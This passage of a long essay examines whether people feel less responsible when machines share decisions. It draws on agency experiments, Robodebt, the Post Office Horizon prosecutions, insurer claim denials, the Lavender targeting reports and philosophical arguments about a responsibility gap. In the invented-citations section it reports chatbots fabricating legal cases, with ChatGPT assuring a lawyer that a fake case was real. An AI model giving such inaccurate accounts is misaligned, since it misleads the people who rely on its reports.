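Participants' earlier mistakes may also explain part of the difference in felt responsibility. In the first nine rounds, people given a single action were right more often because the AI had left them only the correct one. The others had to choose among several and sometimes chose wrongly. By the time they answered the question, many of them had crashed drones through their own mistakes, whereas a person who had always accepted the AI's only option had crashed just once, when the AI was wrong. "The crash" may therefore have meant different things to the two groups.

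The study also lacked a group in which something other than an AI removed the options. A printed safety rule that allowed only one action might have lowered felt responsibility just as much. Faas and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people feel less responsible when they have no real choice, but no evidence that it matters whether a machine took the choice away.

A benefits officer who can continue a flagged payment with one click resembles the participants with two actions, and should feel about as responsible as she would without the software. If she needs a supervisor's signature, she is more like the participants with only one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add "pseudo-choices" to preserve a feeling of responsibility that the person's control does not justify. An officer given such choices would feel responsible for decisions she could not change.

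### The feeling of having caused something

Psychologists also study the more basic sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action caused an effect. This differs from feeling responsible. A driver who skids on ice may feel that he has lost control of the car but still feel responsible for driving too fast. Even so, the agentic shift would be more plausible if machines also weakened the sense of agency.

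Researchers can ask people about their sense of agency, or they can try to measure it indirectly through intentional binding. In this effect, people who choose to press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards tend to judge the interval as shorter than it was. Many researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The method suits this question because participants who want to look blameless are unlikely to think of adjusting their time estimates.

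*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* reports that estimates of the interval grew gradually as a system became more automated. People's ratings of their own agency changed in step, and both followed how much control they actually had. On this evidence, the feeling of agency weakens gradually as a machine takes over more of the task, rather than through the sudden change of state that Milgram described.

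A study by Obhi and Hall suggests that a machine can also have an effect of its own. Participants tapped a touchpad to produce a tone, which a hidden human or computer could supposedly produce too, according to the review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*. The participant always caused the tone, but the researchers gave false information about who had. Another review, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, reports that people showed binding with a human partner whether or not they believed they had caused the tone, but showed none with a computer partner, even when they believed they had caused it.

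This is the best evidence for a loss specific to machines, because the participants caused the tone just as much with a computer as with a human. But the measure may not show what the researchers thought it did. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had 46 Japanese students press virtual buttons with a motorised arm that could also pull on their hand. A student moved the cursor alone, two students moved it together, or a computer chose the button and pulled the student's hand towards it. Students rated how intentionally they felt they had acted, from −3 to 3.

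| Who controlled the cursor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The student alone | 2.57 |
| The student and another student | 0.24 |
| The student and a computer | −2.24 |

The ratings fell sharply when the computer steered, as they should have, because it chose the target and did not respond to what the student wanted. Yet the students' average estimates of the interval did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.30). If binding measured the sense of agency, it should have fallen sharply too. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effect of a movement, and they cite an experiment in which people showed it after only watching a virtual copy of their arm press a button. Among pairs of students, those who felt more in control showed stronger binding, so the measure may still partly reflect who leads. But Obhi and Hall's result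 is no longer good evidence that people felt less agency over their own taps.

A machine's position in the chain of command may matter too. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants ordered a helper to give a stranger real, mildly painful shocks, earning five cents for each. The helper was sometimes a person and sometimes a simple robot. When participants could decide freely, they ordered about 24 shocks out of a possible 60 with either helper. They rated their responsibility at 81 percent with the human and 82 percent with the robot, a difference too small and uncertain to be meaningful. When they merely passed on the experimenter's orders to a human, their rating fell to 56 percent.

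Caspar and colleagues had thought people might feel more agency with a robot helper than with a human one, because a human can share the responsibility. They found no sign of this in the ratings, and no difference between the helpers in a second experiment that used binding. Receiving orders did lower felt responsibility, as in earlier work on people who obey an experimenter. The robot only carried out orders, so the participants resemble a manager who sets the fraud software more than an officer who acts on its flags. A manager who feels less responsible because software stops the payments would be reacting differently from the participants.

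### How the predictions fare

People do sometimes feel less responsible when a machine takes part, as Postman predicted, but this depends mostly on how much control they have lost. Their ratings of their own responsibility fell when a computer could veto a selfish choice, when an AI left them only one option and when a machine pulled their hand. The ratings stayed about the same when an AI left them two options or a robot carried out an order. When researchers compared a machine with a person in the same role, people felt about equally responsible for the outcome in both cases. The part of Postman's account that is specific to computers therefore has little support, although none of these experiments used a system that looked both authoritative and impossible to question.

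The robot studies also don't show that machines have a special effect, since people obeyed robots about as much as they obeyed humans, or somewhat less. If embarrassment before another person explained Milgram's results, we would expect people to obey robots less than they did, unless they also find it awkward to refuse a humanoid robot that speaks to them.

The cover view better explains who turns to machines and when. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. Generous people, who had more reason to feel bad about keeping the money, were more likely to involve it, and so were people who assigned it more responsibility. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have used it because they already meant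 to give less. But excessive trust in the AI is hard to accept as the only explanation for this pattern.

Kirchkamp and Strobel describe related work by Moon and Nass, who found that people who felt dissimilar to a computer tended to blame it for failure and take the credit for success, as someone using the system as an excuse would. But people who felt similar to the computer took the blame themselves and gave it the credit, so not everyone uses the computer as an excuse.

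People who want to shift responsibility also do not always choose a machine. Gogoll and Uhl (2016) let participants delegate a decision that affected a third party to either a person or an algorithm that exactly copied people's past behavior. Only about 27 percent chose the algorithm. Observers gave larger rewards to participants who delegated to a person, whatever the outcome, so the majority may have chosen a person to protect their reputation. Köbis and colleagues found much more cheating when people gave a machine vague instructions, but no clear pattern in how responsible people felt.

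The view that people misplace trust and attention predicts that they will feel about as responsible as usual. The participants with two, four and six actions fit that prediction. This is a weak test, though, because the AI's restrictions in the first nine rounds were correct and nobody had a reason to distrust them. In a better test, people would follow advice they could have recognized as wrong and, before being told of the mistake, report how responsible they felt.

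### Telling a real loss from an excuse

In most of these studies, people were asked how responsible they felt only after they had acted, and in some only after the harm had occurred. A low answer might describe what a person felt when she acted, or what she worked out afterwards to feel or look better. An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying when people answer, who sees the answer and whether the result is good.

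Suppose participants decide whether to stop real payments to strangers. Everyone sees the same file and is equally free to let the payment through. Some receive no recommendation, while others receive the same recommendation from a program, a human adviser or a printed rule, which would separate the program's influence from the institution's. Each participant rates her responsibility only once, because a first answer would influence a second. Invented averages for people who stopped a payment show what the two explanations predict:

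| When people answer, and who sees it | No recommendation | Program, if the loss is real | Program, if it is an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately, before learning the result | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Privately, after learning that the payment was rightly stopped | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| After learning that it was wrongly stopped, to someone who can cut their pay | 80 | 65 | 65 |

If the loss is real, people should feel less responsible from the moment they act, for successes as well as failures. If it is an excuse to tell others, people should rate their responsibility lower only when a low rating might protect them. Kirchkamp and Strobel came close to the conditions in the first row, since their participants answered before they knew the result and the answer could not affect their pay. Their finding suggests that some of the loss is real, at least when people share a decision. But the participants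 had already made a choice that might hurt someone, and they rated their responsibility for an unfair result, so they may have been preparing an excuse to tell themselves.

The researchers could detect that kind of self-deception by paying half of the participants a bonus for every payment they stop. People who deceive themselves should report less responsibility in private mainly when they earn the bonus, while people who have undergone an agentic shift should report less with or without it.

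Participants can rate their responsibility without giving up any money, so the experiment should also test whether they would repay someone they had harmed. After learning that a claimant had wrongly lost his money, each participant could secretly repay him from her own earnings. Suppose people who had followed the program told an observer that they were less responsible than people who had decided alone. If both groups secretly repaid the same amount, those who had followed the program were probably making excuses. If those who had followed the program repaid less, that would be better evidence that they felt less responsible for the harm.

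## What lay behind "the system decided" in documented cases

Researchers cannot run that experiment on real officials, but courts and inquiries have sometimes established what people knew when they relied on a machine. They can make an organisation hand over emails and memos written before anyone complained, and compare these with what the same people said later. The useful questions in each case are what the system did, what people decided, who pointed to the system and in what words, and what any investigation found. The answers are fairly firm for Australia's Robodebt scheme, the British Post Office's prosecutions and lawyers' use of invented citations. For American health insurers and the Israeli army, they rest mostly on allegations and anonymous accounts, which the organisations dispute.

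### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used automated data-matching to reclaim welfare payments from people it had supposedly overpaid. In *Fearful and forceless*, Jones puts the total at A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each.

The system compared a person's yearly income in tax office records with the earnings he had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two didn't match and he could not produce old payslips or bank statements, it spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. This is accurate only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because their income is irregular.

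In a simplified example, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. He correctly reports that he earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, he appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on the benefit and to owe A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

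Anyone could do this sum by hand, so Weizenbaum's worry about programs that nobody understands does not apply. People decided to treat an average as evidence, to make welfare recipients disprove debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and to do both without changing the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure.

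The officials had heard about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that throughout January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services that averaging might need new legislation. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute that mentioned this possibility, and he agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The Royal Commission found that the version of the proposal that went to Cabinet was misleading.

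Ministers and officials mostly defended the Robodebt scheme as the kind of data-matching the government had done for years. Hardly anyone said that a computer had decided. Their defence obscures the decision more than blaming a computer would, because it implies that nothing new had happened and so nobody had needed to decide anything. The name "Robodebt" came from critics, and it emphasises the automation even though ministers and senior officials had chosen the policy.

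The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese's statement as prime minister on the day he received the report, quotes her conclusion that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A tribunal had ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

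Holmes also referred six people for investigation in a sealed chapter. The government has since released the chapter, and the investigations it recommended are complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* adds that he already knew of advice that department had given in 2014.
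- Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017.

The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). Anti-corruption bodies can force witnesses to answer, but in exchange prosecutors can't use the answers against them. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* says Withnell and Wilson may therefore suffer little more than reputational damage.

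Some lower-level staff could see what was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, told the Royal Commission that she had warned her superiors in 2017. She did not trust the system's output or feel like its instrument, but her warning changed nothing because she had no power over the method.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government. In 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned that the government risks repeating Robodebt, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Australia. The centre's example is a tool that sets how much home care an elderly person receives. The tool often underestimates what people need, and assessment staff are not allowed to correct it. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament,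 introduced a bill that would give people an explanation of automated decisions and a right to have them reviewed.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office used a computer system to accuse other people, unlike the benefits officer, who would blame one to excuse herself. From 1999, Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, recorded transactions at British post offices. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Society Gazette.

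The Horizon software produced false shortfalls, but investigators and lawyers at the Post Office made the accusations of theft, and they kept making them after they had reason for doubt. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence at trials had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office still insisted that Horizon was robust, and fought a civil case by subpostmasters until it lost in 2019. The judge, Peter Fraser, compared its position to maintaining that the earth is flat.

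In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction" that it was accurate (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

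The difference between "knew" and "should have known" matters here, because someone who should have known may have trusted the system sincerely but carelessly. Williams may say more about individuals in the five remaining volumes, but in July 2026 he wrote that they were still some months from completion. Williams (2026) explains in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he must first warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The police are waiting for his final report before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that one former general counsel of the Post Office faces a disciplinary tribunal over an allegation that she failed to cooperate with the inquiry, not over the prosecutions.

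The pattern began before Horizon, with an earlier program called Capture that ran on individual computers in branches. After Narinder Aujla's branch in Dudley installed it, he began to see losses he could not explain, and at first he made them up with his own money. The Post Office's helpline told him to roll the losses over to the next week, and each time he did, the total grew. An audit in 1996 put the losses at £10,000. In 1997 a consultancy identified several faults in Capture in a report for the defence of another subpostmaster, Patricia Owen. In March 1998 a court convicted Aujla of theft and sent him to prison for four months. His is now the third Capture conviction that the Criminal Cases Review Commission has referred to the Court of Appeal (*Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC*).

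### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the Post Office's accusations easier to prove. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor could not use a computer record without showing that the computer had been operating properly. The Post Office was among those who wanted this changed, arguing that prosecutions might fail on a technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a presumption that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show it is not.

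A subpostmaster could hardly ever show that the software was at fault, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of bugs and he had only a branch terminal and a shortfall. A magistrate or juror could accept the figures in good faith, because the law gave them no reason to ask who had tested the program.

The ministry has nonetheless doubted that reform would have prevented the scandal. In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, it attributed the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". The argument is serious because a prosecutor who hides bugs from a court can also assure it that there are none. But the presumption made hiding them more effective. Without it, the Post Office would have had to find someone in every contested case who was willing to testify that Horizon worked, and that witness would have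 faced questions.

Aujla's conviction suggests that the old rule was a weak protection too. Section 69 was still in force in March 1998, and it did not prevent his conviction. The House of Lords had decided in 1993 that a prosecutor could satisfy the section without a computer expert, and that a store detective who knew how the tills worked was enough. The rule therefore offered little protection, because the person vouching for the machine did not have to understand it.

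Reform has been slow. When the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025, the justice minister Sarah Sackman warned in a press release against "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The consultation closed that April. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under it, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

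Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that digital evidence is reliable, and that their criminal courts still function. According to Hansard, Lord Keen complained that the government was taking too long, and Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal and seemed to be still arguing that "the computer cannot be wrong".

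Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister appeared ready to deal with the problem through court rules instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing about computer evidence and so left the presumption unchanged.

### Health insurers' denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes how the US insurer used a program called PxDx to compare each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. The program set aside claims that did not match, and a company doctor then signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more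 than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. Patients could still be left with the bill, and whether the program counts as AI has little bearing on who made the decision. If the figures are right, the company's doctors could not have judged the claims, and Cigna's managers must have known this because they had built a process that let a doctor refuse dozens at once. Patients sued in California in 2023. The documents are good evidence of the pace, but they come from press reporting, not court findings.

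UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care an elderly patient will need after leaving hospital. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two dead patients alleged that the company used these estimates to cut off payment and override patients' own doctors. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health publication STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that the company's own doctors decide. The vendor in the invented benefits case likewise replied that the score was only advice.

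The plaintiffs also alleged that the program has an error rate of over 90 percent, a figure that many news reports repeated. They based it on appeals, claiming that patients who appealed won more than nine times out of ten, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, and patients with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal. The alleged success rate on appeal is alarming, but it can't be used as the program's error rate.

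In February 2025, federal judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. Senate subcommittee staff reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The rise fits the plaintiffs' story, but a company could also produce it by telling its doctors to be stricter.

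### Lavender

The most disputed case concerns the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), an article for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who described a program of that name. The officers said that the program rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

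On their account, people made the decisions that mattered most. Commanders chose the rating above which a person became a target, and moved it when they wanted more targets. Early in the war, after checking a sample and finding the program right about 90 percent of the time, they let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At that error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 by mistake. Commanders also decided how many civilians the army could kill to kill one low-ranking suspect.

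*'The machine did it coldly'* (Bethan McKernan and Harry Davies, the Guardian, 2024) quotes two remarks by the officers that bear directly on the agentic shift. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier". Of all the remarks in these cases, this second one comes closest to Postman's account. The speaker was anonymous and had nothing obvious to gain, though he may have been easing his conscience months later.

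The Israeli army rejected the description, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers and the army disagree about both what the program did and who decided. Without the military's records, outsiders can't establish which account is right.

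### Invented citations

Lawyers who cite non-existent cases in court filings are easier to judge, because anyone can look up the citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research in 2023, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases, six of which did not exist. Schwartz told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could produce false content, and that when he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it replied that it was.

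The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using an AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In his view, the mistake became bad faith when they stood by the cases after the court and their opponents had questioned them. Misplaced trust explains the first filing well, but not why the lawyers went on defending the cases for weeks.

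Judges have been more lenient towards people who made only the first mistake. In 2023, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer three fake cases from Google's Bard chatbot, which he thought was a powerful search engine. Judge Jesse Furman called the episode embarrassing but imposed no penalty because he found no bad faith.

By late 2025, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, listed more than 500 cases in which a court had dealt with content invented by AI. Many involved people who represented themselves. The publicity around *Mata* has made ignorance a much weaker excuse for lawyers, and penalties have increased. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case and said that fines were evidently not deterring others. A month earlier, the High Court in London had considered a claim in which 18 of 45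 cited cases did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, found it extraordinary that the solicitor had relied on his client for legal research, which the client had done with AI. She warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings.

Some lawyers blame an assistant. In a Utah appeal in 2025, the lawyer Richard Bednar explained that an unlicensed law clerk had written the filing with ChatGPT, and that the firm had since dismissed the clerk. The court penalised Bednar anyway because he had signed the filing. Judges can easily reject the machine as an excuse in such cases because the person who signs a document is answerable for all of it. Organisations without such a rule have also tried the excuse. Air Canada, for example, argued before a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a customer.

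### What people knew, and how long they had

The evidence that people knew the output was doubtful is strongest for Robodebt, where the anti-corruption commission found that two officials intentionally misled others. But the finding applies to only two people, and the scheme needed hundreds. Many of the rest seem to have assumed that somebody else had checked the law. At the Post Office, the warnings are well documented, but it is unclear which individuals understood them. In both organisations, concealment kept a faulty system running long after someone could have stopped it, as the cover view would predict. However, officials set up Robodebt to save money and the Post Office system to produce reliable accounts, not to have something to blame. They began to protect the systems once admitting the faults would have been damaging.

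People with no stake in the system more often deferred to it sincerely. Jurors believed Horizon's figures, and so did some of Horizon's victims for a while. Aujla paid money into his own branch because he at first assumed the losses were real. Cohen believed the chatbot, and Schwartz probably did too when he first used it. Most of these people trusted that the output was true, which is different from feeling that an act belonged to someone else. Only the officer who found it easier to let a machine choose described anything like that feeling.

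The reported pace makes the state of mind of Cigna's doctors and the Israeli officers almost irrelevant. The last column of the table is based on the ten minutes a proper check took in the benefits office example.

| | Number of decisions | Reported time for each | Total time | Total at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's refusals over two months | 300,000 | 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 50,000 hours |
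| Lavender's list, if officers reviewed everyone on it | 37,000 | 20 seconds | About 206 hours | About 6,170 hours |

A conscientious doctor could have refused to sign, but she could not have worked carefully at that speed. In such a process, the decision belongs to whoever set the pace, and the reviewer mainly supplies a signature. The reviewers had no time to check, so this is not automation bias.

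The Post Office is the clearest case of blame passing downwards. Subpostmasters, the people nearest to the missing money, went to prison for errors in software that they could neither inspect nor change. Elish's operators and the driver in the Tempe crash had at least some part in the accidents they were blamed for, whereas many subpostmasters had done nothing wrong. The dismissed clerk in Utah is a milder example, because the clerk did write the filing. In the Robodebt case, the inquiry and the anti-corruption commission instead traced responsibility up to senior officials, and junior staff fared better than their managers.

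### Scandals are a biased sample

These cases became known because a machine was wrong, many people or important people suffered, and someone had the time or legal power to find out why. They can't show how often people who defer to machines do so sincerely, because nobody documents the cases where an official follows a correct score, or a wrong one that goes unquestioned.

The selection probably exaggerates the role of cover in particular. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 offices use faulty software. In 900, the staff sincerely trust it, and in 100, the managers know about the faults and hide them. Sincere staff tend to correct a fault when they hear of it, so only 2 percent of their offices end in scandal. Managers who hide faults let the harm build up, and 30 percent of their offices end in scandal. That gives 18 scandals with sincere staff and 30 with dishonest managers. Someone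 who studied only the scandals would find concealment in about 63 percent of them, although it occurred in 10 percent of the offices.

Investigators also find some motives more easily than others. An email can prove that a manager knew about a bug, but a tired employee who accepts a flag without thinking doesn't record having done so. Charlotin's database is less skewed than the rest because opposing lawyers and judges routinely check citations, but it still omits invented cases that nobody noticed. No list of scandals would include the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow their risk score when a fault had made it wrong.

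## Can responsibility be handed to a machine at all?

In most of these scandals, someone knew about the fault or could have found it, so "the system decided" is a poor excuse. The excuse is better when nobody knew and nobody could easily have found out. Suppose a bank uses a program that approves or refuses loans and keeps learning from how borrowers repay. A factory closes, several of its former workers default, and the program starts to refuse everyone who has ever worked there, including a nurse who left ten years ago and could easily have repaid. Nobody wrote that rule, and nobody at the bank knew it existed. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible for the refusal.

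### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, argued that in such cases nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The operating instructions tell the user what the machine will do, so he answers for how he uses it, and the manufacturer answers if it behaves differently. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
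3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Human supervision often cannot make up for this. The machine may work too fast or have more information than its operator, or people may be using it precisely because no expert is available.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

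One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to work, and a better programmer could not have prevented them all. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up machines like this, and would have to deal with the responsibility gap in both its morality and its laws.

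The third step is the weakest, because it requires very precise foresight. The bank could not have predicted that its program would refuse this nurse for this reason, but it could have predicted that a program that learns from defaults would sometimes pick up a misleading pattern and refuse people who deserved a loan. Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He writes that if 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible. Yet people are often responsible for harms they could foresee only in general terms. A driver who speeds past a school every morning doesn't know whether he will hit a child, or which one, but that ignorance would not excuse him if he did.

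The step also depends on the machine continuing to learn while in use. Developers now train many systems before release and then keep them fixed, so a bank can test such a system before relying on it. The bank may still be unable to find out why the program refuses a particular applicant, but it can at least discover that the program refuses former factory workers more often.

### Sparrow's killer robots

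The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have already surrendered, and considered three parties who might be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The commander who sent it out could not control what it chose. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to fully control them but are not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

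Sparrow and Matthias drew opposite conclusions from the responsibility gap. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use weapons that make this impossible. His argument is harder to apply to the bank, because many people accept that some harms in ordinary life are nobody's fault, and a mistaken refusal is far less serious than a killing.

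Sparrow's point about punishment matters more for the agentic shift. Responsibility can be handed to a machine only if the machine can bear it. Sparrow did not think the aircraft could, so in his example responsibility disappears rather than passing from the commander to the weapon. His critics mostly agree that the machine cannot bear responsibility, but they deny that the people involved escape it.

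### Choosing to use an unpredictable system

One reply is that people who choose to use a system they cannot predict are responsible for that choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is to blame because he could have decided not to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier time when the person had control.

In the loan case, the bank knew that the program would revise its own rules. It could have used a fixed formula, limited how far the program could change between checks, or had someone compare refusals across groups of applicants every month. If it did none of these things, it is at fault for not knowing about the factory rule. Matthias partly concedes the point when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings, though he adds that no safer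 alternative might have existed. That defence may work for a vehicle exploring Mars, another of his examples, but it is hard to accept from a bank, since banks lent money for centuries without programs that learn.

The reply works less well if the bank was careful. Suppose its loan officers used to wrongly refuse 300 of every 10,000 applicants and the program wrongly refuses 100. The bank tested the program thoroughly, reviews its refusals every month and lets applicants appeal quickly to a person who can reverse a refusal. It probably did nothing wrong by adopting the program, although an officer would have approved some of the 100, perhaps including the nurse.

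If so, nobody is to blame for the refusal. But nobody is to blame either when a conscientious loan officer refuses a good applicant through an honest mistake. The careful bank therefore does leave a gap in responsibility, but people can leave the same kind of gap without machines. The gap would be more worrying if the bank were careless and used its program's complexity to pass off avoidable errors as honest ones.

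### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a different solution for military robots in 2015. Someone of high enough standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the robots do, even if nothing else connects her to the harm. They called this "blank check" responsibility. The bank's lending director could likewise sign a statement accepting responsibility for every wrongful refusal.

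If the director signed, the nurse would know whom to ask for an explanation and who had to put the mistake right, and the director would have a strong reason to test the program. But she can't make herself blameworthy by signing. If she took every reasonable precaution and the program still went wrong, she would owe the nurse what she had promised without being to blame, much as a guarantor owes a debt that someone else ran up and failed to pay.

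A bank could also abuse this arrangement by asking a junior employee to sign, deliberately creating a moral crumple zone. The promise is fair only if the person making it can refuse, and has the power to change the program or switch it off.

### Answering for people one cannot predict

Commanders and managers already answer for subordinates whose actions they cannot always foresee. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argued that the case for a responsibility gap rests on the false assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. In his view, a superior can be morally responsible because she is in command.

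A branch manager with ten loan officers doesn't know what each will decide, but she still has a good deal of control, because she trains them, sets the lending policy, reads their files and can stop them from making loans. The bank has similar powers over its program, and in one respect it has more, since it can test the program on thousands of applications before using it on real ones. If the manager's limited control is enough to make her answerable for her staff, the bank's control over its program seems enough to make the bank answerable for the program.

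When a loan officer refuses someone out of spite, he takes much of the blame and the manager answers only for supervising him badly. When the program refuses the nurse, the manager's share stays the same, but nobody is in the officer's position. The officer earned his share of the blame by being spiteful, and the program has no spite. If there was less wrongdoing, people should expect less blame, so a defender of the gap can't simply say that the officer's share has gone missing.

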